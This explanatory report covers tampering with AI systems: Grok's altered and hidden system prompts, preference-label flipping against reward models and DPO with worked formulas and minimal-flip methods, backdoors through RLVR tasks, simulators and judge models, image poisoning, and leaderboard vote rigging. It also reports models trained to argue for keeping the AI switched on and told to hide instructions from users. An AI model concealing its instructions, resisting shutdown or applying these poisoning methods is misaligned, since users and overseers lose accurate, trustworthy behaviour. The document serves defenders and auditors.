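The second change came on 14 May 2025, when Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about a baseball player's salary, a wrestling match and how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) credits Aric Toler, a reporter at the New York Times, with first documenting the behaviour. Gizmodo and CNBC then confirmed it independently.

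VentureBeat reproduces xAI's explanation in full. At about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, somebody made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company already had a code review process for prompt changes, and whoever made this one got round it. xAI gave no end time, but The Decoder reported on 16 May that the company had restored the earlier prompt, so the altered version was live for two days or so at most. The company made three promises:

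- to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change;
- to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review;
- to set up a team, working around the clock, to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed.

xAI did not publish the offending instruction or name the person who wrote it. The AI Futures Project quotes a version that Grok itself supplied, while warning that Grok may have invented it. In that version, Grok had to accept the claims as real and make sure its answers reflected them "even if the query is unrelated". This would explain the replies about baseball. It would also explain why the edit failed so quickly. An instruction limited to questions about South Africa would have produced far fewer odd answers, and users might have taken them for ordinary bias.

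Outsiders have only xAI's word that both changes were unauthorised. The explanation suits the company, and many people doubted it because Musk had promoted similar claims about South Africa. A signed record of who approved and deployed each version could settle the matter, at least for an auditor. It is also unclear how xAI kept its second promise. Two months later, members of Congress asked the company which checks it had put in place (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

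They wrote because of a third incident, which xAI described as a mistake. On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. According to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI had updated some code "upstream" of the bot at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, and the update unexpectedly restored a set of old instructions. These were live for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot. Engineers then tried removing parts of the instructions to find the lines responsible. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand a post's tone and context and reflect them in its reply, which led it to echo any hatred already in the thread.

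If this account is right, the July incident was a failure of change control rather than deliberate tampering. The fault lay in the code that assembles the instructions, so a check on the current prompt file alone could have passed while Grok received different instructions. An attacker could use the same route, so the distinction matters less to a defender than it might seem. The instruction about tone also looks harmless, and a second reviewer might well have approved it.

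The prompt may not fully explain Grok's behavior either. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that changing the prompt could not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. On this view, training had left Grok unusually easy to push that way. The same edit can do much more damage to one model than to another, so owners cannot judge the risk from the text alone.

### Instructions that come from a supplier

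A company that builds on another firm's model also depends on text it did not write. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's developer API. It answered correctly, although he had not given it the date. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the date in French. OpenAI was evidently supplying hidden text that his instructions did not replace. Another user extracted what seemed to be the full text, which also set the default level of detail for answers at 3 on a scale of 10. Willison thought the extract was probably accurate but could not confirm it.

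This was not tampering, since OpenAI is entitled to instruct its own model, and nothing in the extracted text looks harmful. But it shows that a supplier, or an intruder at a supplier, could reach every customer's product at once with one edit to the hidden text. If the bank had built its assistant on this model, its own prompt file would be unchanged and would pass any integrity check. The bank could notice the edit only from the assistant's behaviour, for instance by asking it the same questions every day and comparing the answers with saved ones.

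Mistral, a French AI company, released its coding agent Vibe as open source, with the important prompts in separate text files. Customers can inspect such files and keep a copy of the version they approved, which they cannot do with OpenAI's hidden text. But anyone who can get a change accepted into the project can alter the instructions for everyone who installs the next version. Edits to these files deserve the same scrutiny as edits to code, even though the files look like documentation.

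### Approved changes that users cannot see

Some edits pass every step of a company's approval process and still deceive the system's users. The AI Futures Project describes an example from 2024, when the prompt for Google's image generator told the model to specify different genders and ethnicities if the user had not, and not to mention or reveal the guideline. Users learned of the instruction when they asked for images of Vikings and Nazi soldiers and received images of black and brown people.

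A published instruction can also stay hidden from users in conversation. In July 2025, xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported the complaints that followed. Willison quotes the instruction, which adds that there is "No need to repeat this to the user." The text was public on GitHub, but few people who ask a chatbot about the news will check there first.

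Owners can change a procedure just as quietly. DiResta and Robertson (2026) report in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* that xAI's machine-written encyclopaedia stopped checking proposed edits in April 2026 without telling its users. In a lawsuit described by the Future of Life Institute, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that OpenAI deliberately removed long-standing safety protocols from its policy documents in the weeks and months before his death.

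Changes like these would pass an integrity check, so somebody has to compare each one with what the company has promised. If the bank tells customers that its assistant recommends the cheapest suitable account, and its board then approves an instruction to recommend the most profitable one, the approval does not make the instruction legitimate. If the bank has promised nothing, the case is less clear. Customers may still have assumed that the advice was impartial, but the bank could reply that shops often recommend their own products.

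Secrecy alone proves little, because some standards have to be secret. If the bank published its fraud threshold, criminals could write messages that score just below it. The AI Futures Project, which otherwise wants prompts and model specifications made public, accepts that a company should redact a list of dangerous weapons techniques. It suggests that the company explain what it has removed and have outside experts confirm that the redacted part contains nothing else. Similarly, the bank could show its thresholds to an auditor who does not report to the executives who set them.

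### What a published prompt can show

Publishing an AI system's instructions lets outsiders read them and see when they change. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude chat products, and Willison turned the archive into a series of files so that he could compare versions. Grok 4 had been looking up Musk's opinions before answering some controversial questions, and xAI said this was because the model reasoned that it should align itself with the company. In mid-July 2025, xAI added a line telling Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, and anyone could read the edit on GitHub (Willison, 2025).

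But the published text may differ from the text in use. In the same month, Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one of the lines xAI blamed for the antisemitic replies had never appeared in its published prompts. The incomplete record had misled Willison himself, who had earlier guessed that different lines were the cause. He blamed the gap on xAI updating the repository by hand, and recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live.

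xAI's later record is mixed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI in November 2025 with regularly releasing the full text for its Grok products, but did not test whether that text was in use. In January 2026, during a scandal over sexualised images of women and children, Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* noted that xAI had last updated its published safety guidelines two months earlier. In late May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository, dated the last change to six months earlier. The prompts may not have changed in that time, but it seems more likely that xAI had stopped updating the repository. In April, Willison had already called Anthropic the only major AI company to publish the prompts of its chat products. The framework that xAI issued in December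 2025 lists system prompts among its safeguards but not among the things it may publish. A newer version of the framework (xAI, 2026) took effect on 30 June.

Even an accurate published prompt shows only part of what shapes a model's answers. Anthropic's published prompts do not apply to its API, and the Future of Life Institute cites Willison's finding that they omitted the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. They also leave out filters, thresholds and the effects of training. The Decoder reported that after xAI removed the February instruction, Grok's answers about Musk and Trump as sources of misinformation stayed milder than before, although xAI said in April that the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspected further training or some adjustment on xAI's servers. The AI Futures Project expects a company with a patient plan to manipulate opinion to use training because its effects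 do not appear in the prompt, and therefore wants companies to publish their model specifications too. Finding loyalties trained into a model's weights requires tests other than reading its prompt.

Asking a chatbot for its prompt is a weak substitute for having the company publish it. When a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy refused to reveal its prompt, Willison first thought this was a policy, then that it might be a display fault. He also considered that the model might be finding the ordinary Grok 4's prompt through a web search, and concluded that nobody outside the company could tell what was happening. He trusts an extracted prompt more when several different requests produce the same text, as they did for ChatGPT's study mode.

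A company could also publish one prompt and secretly use another. The AI Futures Project thinks ordinary law deals with this reasonably well, since regulators, investors and journalists punish an outright lie more severely than silence, and it wants legal protection for employees who report such a lie. This may deter a company, but it does less to deter a single insider, who can change the live prompt and leave the published copy as it is without lying to anyone. Only the company, or an auditor it lets in, can catch the insider by comparing the published text with what the servers send to the model. Requiring a second person to approve and sign each prompt before it goes live would stop the insider earlier, provided that the servers reject unsigned prompts.

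## Falsified preference labels and reward models

A false preference label is harder to recognise than an edited prompt, because honest people often disagree about which of two answers is better. It also affects the assistant less directly, because it acts only through training.

### From a label to a model's behaviour

Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant about a payment she doesn't recognise. Answer A tells her how to freeze her card, and answer B tells her to wait a few days in case she has forgotten a purchase. The bank pays people to say which answer is better, then has to turn their judgements into a *reward* for each answer, a number that training can increase.

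Developers usually assume that people's choices follow the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. If the answers have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that somebody prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

How often people choose A depends only on the gap between the two rewards. They choose it half the time when the rewards are equal and 73% of the time when A's reward is higher by 1.

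A reward model estimates r for any question and answer. To train it, developers adjust its parameters to minimise a loss, which adds up one term for every label:

loss = −Σ log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer)).

Each labeled pair of answers adds a term to the reward model's loss, and that term is small when the model scores the preferred answer well above the rejected one. A flipped label swaps the two answers, so training pushes their rewards in the wrong direction. The loss doesn't account for who wrote a label or why, so a falsified label carries the same weight as a genuine one.

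The bank next trains the assistant to earn high rewards. Reward models are unreliable on answers very different from those they trained on, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The assistant's training maximises

average reward − τ × D(π, π₀).

Here π stands for the assistant's probabilities of giving each answer, and π₀ for the starting model's. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the first set of probabilities has moved from the second, and τ is the weight of the penalty. The best possible assistant under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/τ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For two answers, this gives

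π(A)/π(B) = π₀(A)/π₀(B) × e^((r(A) − r(B))/τ).

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It uses the last formula in reverse. If an assistant is the best possible one for some reward, the reward gap between two answers must equal τ times the logarithm of the factor by which training changed their odds. Putting that into the reward model's loss gives

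loss = −Σ log σ(τ log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − τ log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]),

which contains only the assistant's own probabilities, so the bank can train the assistant on the labels directly. In theory the two methods have the same best solution. DPO leaves the bank with one model fewer to protect, but the labels then act on the assistant with no reward model in between for an auditor to examine.

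### Forty flipped labels

Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and 80 prefer A. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability of preferring A is 80%, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln(80/20) = 1.39. If the starting model gives the two answers equal probability and τ is 0.5, the trained assistant's odds of giving A rather than B are e^(1.39/0.5), or 16 to 1.

An attacker flips 40 of the 80 labels that favour A, leaving 40 for A and 60 for B. The gap becomes ln(40/60) = −0.41, and the odds of the assistant choosing A over B fall to about 0.44 to 1. The assistant now tells more than two in three such customers to wait, when before it told nearly all of them to freeze their cards.

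The table shows how often the assistant gives A after different numbers of flips. Its last column uses a penalty weight of 0.1, a common setting for DPO.

| Labels flipped | Labels for A and B | Reward gap | Gives A, τ = 0.5 | Gives A, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 and 20 | 1.39 | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 70 and 30 | 0.85 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 50 and 50 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 35 | 45 and 55 | −0.20 | 40% | 12% |
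| 40 | 40 and 60 | −0.41 | 31% | 2% |

With the lighter penalty, flipping ten labels changes almost nothing, but flipping a few more than half the labels reverses the assistant's behaviour. Training usually stops before it reaches the theoretical optimum, so actual changes would be less extreme.

Testing the reward model on held-out labels is a poor way for the bank to detect tampering if those labels come from the same falsified file. A reward model trained on the honest labels matches 80% of its held-out labels, and one trained on the falsified labels matches 60%. The bank could easily attribute the lower figure to real disagreement among people about the question. An attacker who flipped 60 labels instead of 40 would bring the figure back up to 80%, with the model scoring B higher.

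In preference datasets, most comparisons have one label or a handful, and the reward model generalises from one question to others. A false label therefore also changes the rewards of answers that nobody compared, and an attacker can choose to falsify the labels whose side effects help them most.

### The fewest flips that reach a target

Researchers first tested whether poisoned preferences could control a model at all. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr described using poisoned human feedback to create a universal jailbreak backdoor, a single trigger that would get a model past its safety training whatever the question. Their attacker could add his own examples to the data. RankPoison, published by Wang and colleagues in 2024, needed less access because it only flipped existing labels, chosen so that the trained model would write longer answers and otherwise behave much as before. In 2025, Fu and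 colleagues published PoisonBench, a benchmark for comparing how vulnerable language models are to poisoned data.

When an attack fails with 1,000 flipped labels, a defender still cannot tell whether a better choice of 1,000 would succeed. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025, presented at AAAI 2026), Kusaka, Saito and colleagues therefore looked for the smallest number of flips that produces a given reward model. Their attacker is an annotator who can set any label but cannot change the questions or the answers.

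The analysis starts from how a reward model computes its score. A language model turns a question and answer into a list of numbers, called *features*, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. In a simple case, the only feature is the answer's length, people generally prefer shorter answers, and an attacker wants the reward model to favour longer ones. Flipping one label where the answers differ by 400 words has the same effect on the trained weight as flipping four labels where they differ by 100 words. RankPoison or a careless attacker might flip four labels when one would be enough.

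The same thing happens with many features. Let θᵢ be the fraction of annotators who prefer the first answer in comparison i, and let dᵢ be the list of differences between the two answers' features. Training ends at the reward model for which

Σ dᵢ(θᵢ − σ(gapᵢ)) = 0,

where gapᵢ is the reward gap that the model predicts for that comparison. This is n equations, one for each feature, and the labels enter them only through n totals, Σ dᵢθᵢ. Any two sets of labels with the same totals produce the same reward model. If a dataset has N comparisons and N is much larger than n, a great many sets of labels share the same totals, and the attacker can pick the one with the fewest flips. If there are at least as many features as comparisons, there is usually only one such set, and he can save nothing.

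Finding the smallest set of labels to falsify is an ordinary linear programming problem if the attacker can falsify fractions of a label. Kusaka and colleagues solve it and then round the fractions to whole labels, so the final reward model slightly misses the attacker's target. Rounding causes less error when each comparison has several labels, which helps the attacker slightly, although having more annotators also makes it harder for any one of them to control the result.

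The paper also derives a minimum number of labels that an attack must flip. The calculation starts with the change the attack makes to the labels and removes the part that cancels out in the totals. The minimum is the sum of the squares of the remaining entries, divided by the largest of their absolute values. An owner can use this number when deciding how many comparisons to give an outside contractor, because a contractor who writes fewer labels than the minimum cannot produce the attacker's reward model alone.

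The theory assumes that training leaves the features fixed. In practice, training often adjusts them, and the safe minimum can then be much lower. Kusaka and colleagues also calculate a worst case for this situation, but they consider it too pessimistic to be likely.

One study used RankPoison to flip 5% of the labels in public preference datasets, then searched for a smaller set of flips to see how many fewer an attacker could use. It trained three language models with DPO, updating all of their parameters, and measured how much longer their answers were than those of a model trained on unaltered labels. The table orders the results by the number of comparisons per feature, calculated from the study's figures.

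| Dataset and model | Comparisons per feature | Flips saved | Increase in length, RankPoison | Increase in length, fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
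| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |

The savings rank in the order that the theory predicts. There were no savings on a third dataset, which had fewer comparisons than features. On artificial data, savings began at around five comparisons per feature. On HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 comparisons, the largest saving cut the number of label flips from about 8,000 to 5,600.

It is less clear whether the attack with fewer flips is as strong as the original. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, the increase in length was half as large, and the reported error is far too small to explain the difference. For the two Llama models on the same dataset, the errors are large enough to explain the difference, and in the last row the attack with fewer flips worked better than the original. A defender who counts the flips in a known attack will overestimate how many an attacker needs, especially when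 the dataset is large. A bigger model, with more features, somewhat raises the number needed, but collecting more comparisons without changing the model gives the attacker more ways to reduce it.

### Choosing whole labels to flip

The mathematics is easier if an attacker can change a label by a fraction, but in practice the attacker has to flip whole labels. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies the whole-label problem for DPO. In offline RLHF, the developer trains on preference data collected beforehand, so the attacker can examine the finished dataset.

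Their method depends on the gradient, the adjustment that a comparison makes to the model's parameters during training. Let z be the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss for answers A and B. A label that favours A adds −log σ(z) to the loss, which changes with z at the rate σ(z) − 1. If someone flips the label, this term becomes −log σ(−z), which changes at the rate σ(z). The two rates differ by 1 for every z. In a *log-linear* model, where the logarithm of an answer's odds is a weighted sum of fixed features, a flip therefore shifts the gradient by τ times the difference between the two answers' features. This shift stays the same throughout training, and the attacker can calculate it beforehand.

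An attacker with a target model in mind can then start by calculating g, the gradient that honest labels would produce at that target. This gradient would pull the model away from the target, so he needs a set of flips whose shifts add up to −g. The same sum of feature differences appears in the work of Kusaka and colleagues, but when each label must be either flipped or left alone, no known method can quickly decide, in general, whether a suitable set exists.

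Two limits help the defender. Features in this model have a length of at most 1, so one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2τ, and reaching the target exactly takes at least |g|/(2τ) flips. The limit becomes stricter when the shifts point in different directions. If every shift has length 1 and no two have a correlation above 0.2, ten flips can move the gradient by at most √(10 + 0.2 × 10 × 9), or about 5.3, compared with 10 if they all pointed the same way. If |g| is larger than 5.3 in this case, no choice of ten flips can reach the target exactly.

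Yang and colleagues tested two search methods on real comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. In the test they ran on both methods, they secretly chose 7 of 50 labels, worked out the model that flipping them would produce, and used each method to search for flips that lead to this target model. Both methods found the same seven in under a second. The retrained model was about 0.224 away from the honestly trained one, roughly 19 times its distance from the target.

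The test shows that calculating which labels to flip takes little computation. But Yang and colleagues built the target from seven flips, which were 14% of the data, so the test doesn't show that a few flips are enough to reach a goal an attacker actually wants. The attacker must also know the dataset and the features. In a modern language model, the features change during training, which changes the shift from each flip, so calculations made in advance would be less accurate.

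Five months later, the same three researchers proposed a defence that uses the same calculation (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*). The owner guesses an upper limit K on the number of false labels, ranks all comparisons by how far a flip would shift the gradient, and removes the top K before training. Another version keeps them but gives them less weight. Flipping a label reverses the direction of the shift but doesn't change its size, so the attacker cannot change the ranking. The owner doesn't need to know which labels are false or have a clean set for comparison.

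The owner also throws away honest labels, and the comparisons at the top of the ranking may be the most informative ones because their two answers differ most. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how far training can stray from what clean data would have produced, allowing for the loss of honest labels and for false labels that survive. Their general formula never guarantees, on its own, a smaller error than doing nothing. Without any defence, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most the sum of the K largest shifts divided by the number of comparisons, and the formula for the defended system contains that same term plus two more. The defence helps if the removed comparisons resemble the rest closely enough that the owner loses little by dropping them. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, removal helped most when the attacker had concentrated on the comparisons with the largest shifts,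 as a well-informed attacker would.

### Honest labels on crafted images

All of these attacks leave false labels, which an owner has some chance of noticing by asking other people to judge the same comparisons. *BADREWARD* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which every label can be honest. The target is a model that makes images from written descriptions. Its developers train a reward model on pairs of images, each labelled to show which image people prefer. The attacker cannot change the labels and can only submit images for people to judge.

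The attack works because people see the picture itself, while the reward model receives only the features that an image encoder extracts from it. The attacker makes tiny changes to an ordinary picture until its features closely match those of a different picture containing, for example, blood on the ground. The changed picture still looks ordinary to annotators, who prefer it to a second image for ordinary reasons, and the reward model learns to reward the features of blood. When the developers then train the image generator on those rewards, it learns to add blood.

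The attacker ties the effect to a phrase in the description, so the model behaves normally without it. In Duan and colleagues' examples, "traffic accident" leads to blood, "old" to eyeglasses and "attractive lady" to black skin. They tested two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, using a reward model trained on 13,000 honest comparisons plus the poisoned ones. They report that the attack consistently steered the results.

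The attacker supposedly knows nothing about the reward model, but he adjusts his images with CLIP, a widely used image encoder that the experiment's reward model also uses. Many real reward models use CLIP too, so this overlap is plausible, but it makes the attack easier than one on an unknown system. The attack also depends on annotators choosing the crafted image, which the attacker can encourage but not guarantee.

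In this attack, signed labels from trusted annotators would all be genuine, and a second group of annotators would probably agree with the first. The owner of a preference dataset would therefore need to know who supplied the images as well as who judged them.

### When the model shapes its own preference data

Preference data can also teach a model unwanted behaviour even when every label is honest and no outsider has supplied any of the data. The answers that people compare usually come from the model being trained. If its better answers happen to share an irrelevant trait, people will choose them for their quality, but the labels will favour the trait too, because they record which answer won and not why.

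In *Alignment Tampering* (2026, ICML), Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to give two kinds of answer whenever a question contained the words "can you". About half of these answers were helpful and safe but repeatedly mentioned "AI". The rest were poor or harmful and did not mention it. The model then went through ordinary preference training. It gave four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and another model, GPT-4.1, ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness. Each comparison paired the best and worst answers to a prompt.

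In 41% of comparisons, the winning answer mentioned AI and the losing answer did not, while the reverse happened in 0.12%. Given two otherwise similar answers, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time. Twenty human annotators produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%. But the reward model trained on these comparisons learned to favor the word, choosing the version with "AI" in 77% of similar pairs.

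Before preference training, 19% of the model's answers mentioned AI. Afterwards nearly all of them did, both with reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores and with DPO. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers, without further training the assistant, raised the share from 20% to 60%. The same selection method also amplified nine other traits, including sexist claims, praise for Tesla or Coca-Cola, and arguments for keeping the AI switched on. The answers also got better, so an owner who tracked only quality would have concluded that the training had worked.

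Hahm and colleagues then took the mechanism apart:

- When the answers with and without "AI" were about equally good, selection did not increase the share that mentioned it. When the ones with "AI" were only slightly better, the share rose from 11% to 33%.
- The trigger was unnecessary. A model that showed the same pattern on all questions went from 45% to 97%.
- Replacing the reward model did not solve the problem. Four independent reward models, all of which disliked the word in similar pairs, still selected more answers that contained it, because those were the better answers this model had to offer.
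- The biased preference data also affected models without the original flaw, but much less. Reinforcement learning raised the share from 10% to 21% in one such model and from 11% to 15% in another.
- Mixing a few biased comparisons into an honest dataset had no clear effect at 3%, but at 5% the selected answers were about as biased as with the original data.

Hahm and colleagues call the effect "alignment tampering", but it can occur without tampering, false labels or any intention on the model's part. If the link between quality and an unwanted trait arose by accident, the preference data would be a badly designed standard rather than a captured one. Hahm and colleagues created the link on purpose, using bad answers that were sometimes dangerous, and they say it is still an open question whether ordinary training produces anything similar. The result for slightly better answers suggests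 that the link doesn't have to be strong.

An attacker could also create the link deliberately. A supplier could tamper with the starting model, selling the bank one whose best answers all recommend one investment fund. The bank's own annotators would then favour the fund by honestly choosing the best answers. Somebody could also tamper with the choice of answers to compare, by publishing a preference dataset built from such a model's answers. The labels would look the same as in an accident, so the bank could tell the difference only from records of where the model and the answers came from.

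The known fixes reduce the unwanted trait mainly by giving up some of the improvement in quality. Hahm and colleagues tested three reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features, where the unwanted trait was mentioning AI. They measured quality by how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, so 50% means no improvement. WARM, which averages the parameters of several reward models, reached more than 90% on quality, but by then every answer mentioned AI. With InfoRM, which discards information that does not help to predict the labels, at most 59% of answers mentioned AI, and quality reached 64%. With RRM, which adds comparisons with answers to unrelated questions, the share of answers mentioning AI reached 67% and quality reached 70%.

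They also tried repeating the process, with fresh comparisons from the latest model in each round. The trait spread quickly in the first three rounds and more slowly in the fourth, and training largely stopped amplifying it in the fifth. By then, 65% of comparisons had "AI" in both answers, so the labels on those comparisons no longer gave the word an advantage. But quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round, and the bank would have had to pay for five rounds of labelling to reach that point. A detector that looks for two distinct clusters among a model's answers was no substitute, since 56% of the prompts it flagged were false alarms.

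## Compromised verifiers, judges and answer keys

A program can check some answers without human comparison, for example by comparing a sum with an answer key or running code against a set of tests. Developers now train models on the resulting scores, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and they test finished models in much the same way. The scores take little human effort to produce, and many developers have assumed that they are hard to cheat.

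### How automatic marking works

Suppose the bank trains its assistant on questions about fees. The assistant writes eight answers to a question, and the verifier gives each one a mark, r, of 1 or 0. A common training method then calculates

advantage = (r − average mark) / standard deviation of the marks

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If two of the eight answers pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the assistant learns nothing from that question. The formula contains only the marks, so a wrong answer that passes gets the same push as a right one.

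In testing, the marks go into a score that people use to choose a model or approve its release. An attacker can interfere at several points:

| Part | Possible change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Someone adds questions on which only bad behaviour earns a mark | The verifier follows its rules, and training teaches the behaviour |
| Expected answer | Someone enters a wrong fee in the key | Right answers fail and wrong ones pass, on those questions only |
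| Checking program | A new rule passes any answer containing a certain phrase | Scores rise as the model learns the phrase |
| Judge model | Someone trains the judge on false marks | The judge marks normally until a trigger appears |
| Marking instructions | New text tells the judge to overlook missing warnings | The judge obeys, and unsafe answers pass |
| Simulator | The simulated world reacts differently in a few situations | The agent learns a bad habit from honest rewards |
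| Published score | Someone votes dishonestly or edits the results | The model stays the same, but more people choose it |

### Poisoned tasks with an honest verifier

An attacker can corrupt this kind of training without altering the verifier. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, added 200 poisoned items (about 2% of the data) to sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in mathematics, science or programming. On these items, a model could earn its mark only by also complying with a harmful request. The verifier checked only the final answer, and did so correctly, but its marks rewarded compliance and penalised refusal.

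The experiments involved training five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Without the trigger, safety scores stayed within 0.6 percentage points of those of models trained on clean data, and scores on the ordinary task stayed within 1.4. With the trigger, safety fell by an average of 73%, according to the paper's abstract. The results for individual models suggest a somewhat smaller change, with the share of harmful answers rising from 9–25% to 60–76%, an average increase of about 55 percentage points.

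About 200 poisoned items worked equally well regardless of the amount of clean data. The behaviour also spread to kinds of harm that the poisoned items had not covered. Four defences reduced the attack's success by only about 10% on average. Under the two that specifically target backdoors, the backdoor taught through verified rewards still worked 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 24% to 29% for one taught by imitating examples. The attack's main weakness is its trigger, a long instruction that a filter is more likely to catch than a single odd word.

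An owner who checks only the marking code would therefore miss this attack. The questions are also part of the standard, so someone has to work out what a model could do to earn a mark on each one.

### Simulators that need no access to rewards

Robots and game-playing agents often train in a simulator, a program that receives the agent's action and returns the new state of the world. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who releases a useful simulator with a hidden change. The victim calculates the rewards in separate code, which the attacker can neither read nor alter. Earlier backdoor attacks on such agents relied on access to this code.

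The altered simulator shows the agent a trigger in a small share of training states. If the agent then takes the attacker's chosen action, the simulation continues normally. If it does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for several steps. Random actions do badly at nearly any task, so the victim's own reward code gives the agent less reward, and the agent learns to take the attacker's action when it sees the trigger.

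Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best strategy in the altered simulator both performs the intended task and obeys the trigger, as long as random behaviour is never the best choice. They report that their attack matched or outperformed attacks with more access on simulated robots and Atari games. They also transferred a backdoor to a real wheeled robot, which accelerated at a crossing and crashed when the trigger appeared.

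The reward code would pass an integrity check, and an inspection of the simulated physics might find nothing wrong, because the attack doesn't change the physics. The victim would be more likely to notice the attack if they logged each action the agent chose along with the movement that followed.

### Judges with a backdoor

When no program can check an answer, developers often ask a language model to judge it. An attacker can poison the judge's training data. In *BadJudge* (2025), Tong, Wang and colleagues trained a judge with 7 billion parameters to score answers from 1 to 5, and poisoned 10% of its training data with a trigger. The attacker also owned one of the models being scored and trained it to include the trigger in every answer.

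The table gives the average score of the attacker's model when the trigger was a rare word. The last three columns show the score after each of three defences.

| What the attacker controls | Clean judge | Poisoned judge | Worked examples added to the judge's prompt | Further training on clean data | Merging with another judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, as when posting on a website | 1.31 | 2.33 | 3.24 | 2.46 | 2.38 |
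| Text and labels, as an annotator might | 1.35 | 2.96 | 1.59 | 1.49 | 1.60 |
| Text, labels and the choice of records | 1.51 | 4.90 | 4.65 | 2.79 | 1.62 |

An attacker with full control of the poisoned records needed far fewer of them. Poisoning 1% of the data raised the score from 1.4 to 4.6. An attacker who could only post text had less success, and got no benefit from two subtler triggers based on style and sentence structure.

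Merging averages the judge's parameters with those of a second judge built from the same starting model. Against the strongest attacker, it cut the share of answers given top marks from 93.8% to zero. It worked even though both judges were poisoned, apparently because averaging weakens what each has learned about the trigger. It did nothing against the weakest attacker, whose gain was already small. Further training on clean data also helped, but it lowered the judge's agreement with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini from 45% to 35%.

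That agreement had been only 42.5% before poisoning, so it was not a demanding test of the judge. Tong and colleagues got a clearer result with a safety filter. After they poisoned 10% of its training data, it passed 83% of harmful prompts that contained the trigger, up from 45%, while its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 92.7%.

### Manipulated leaderboards

Many buyers choose a model from a public leaderboard. If the leaderboard uses a fixed test, a developer can cheat by training on the test questions. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) cites work by Suri and colleagues that subverted leaderboards in this way. Other leaderboards, such as Chatbot Arena (now LMArena), show visitors two anonymous answers and ask which is better. They turn the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that reward models also use.

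The arena keeps models anonymous to stop people from voting for a favourite, but Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), working with its developers, found that simple statistics on the words in an answer could identify a chosen model with over 95% accuracy (*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*). In their simulations, roughly a thousand dishonest votes could shift the ranking. Moving one model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes but required about 206,000 interactions, because the attacker had to keep asking questions until that model appeared.

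Attackers can avoid much of this waiting by also rigging votes between other models. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, point out that these votes affect the target's rank too, since each model's score depends on the others. In *InterPol* (2026), moving the target from fifth place to first took 45,800 interactions when attackers only voted for it, and 22,200 when they also voted down higher-ranked rivals.

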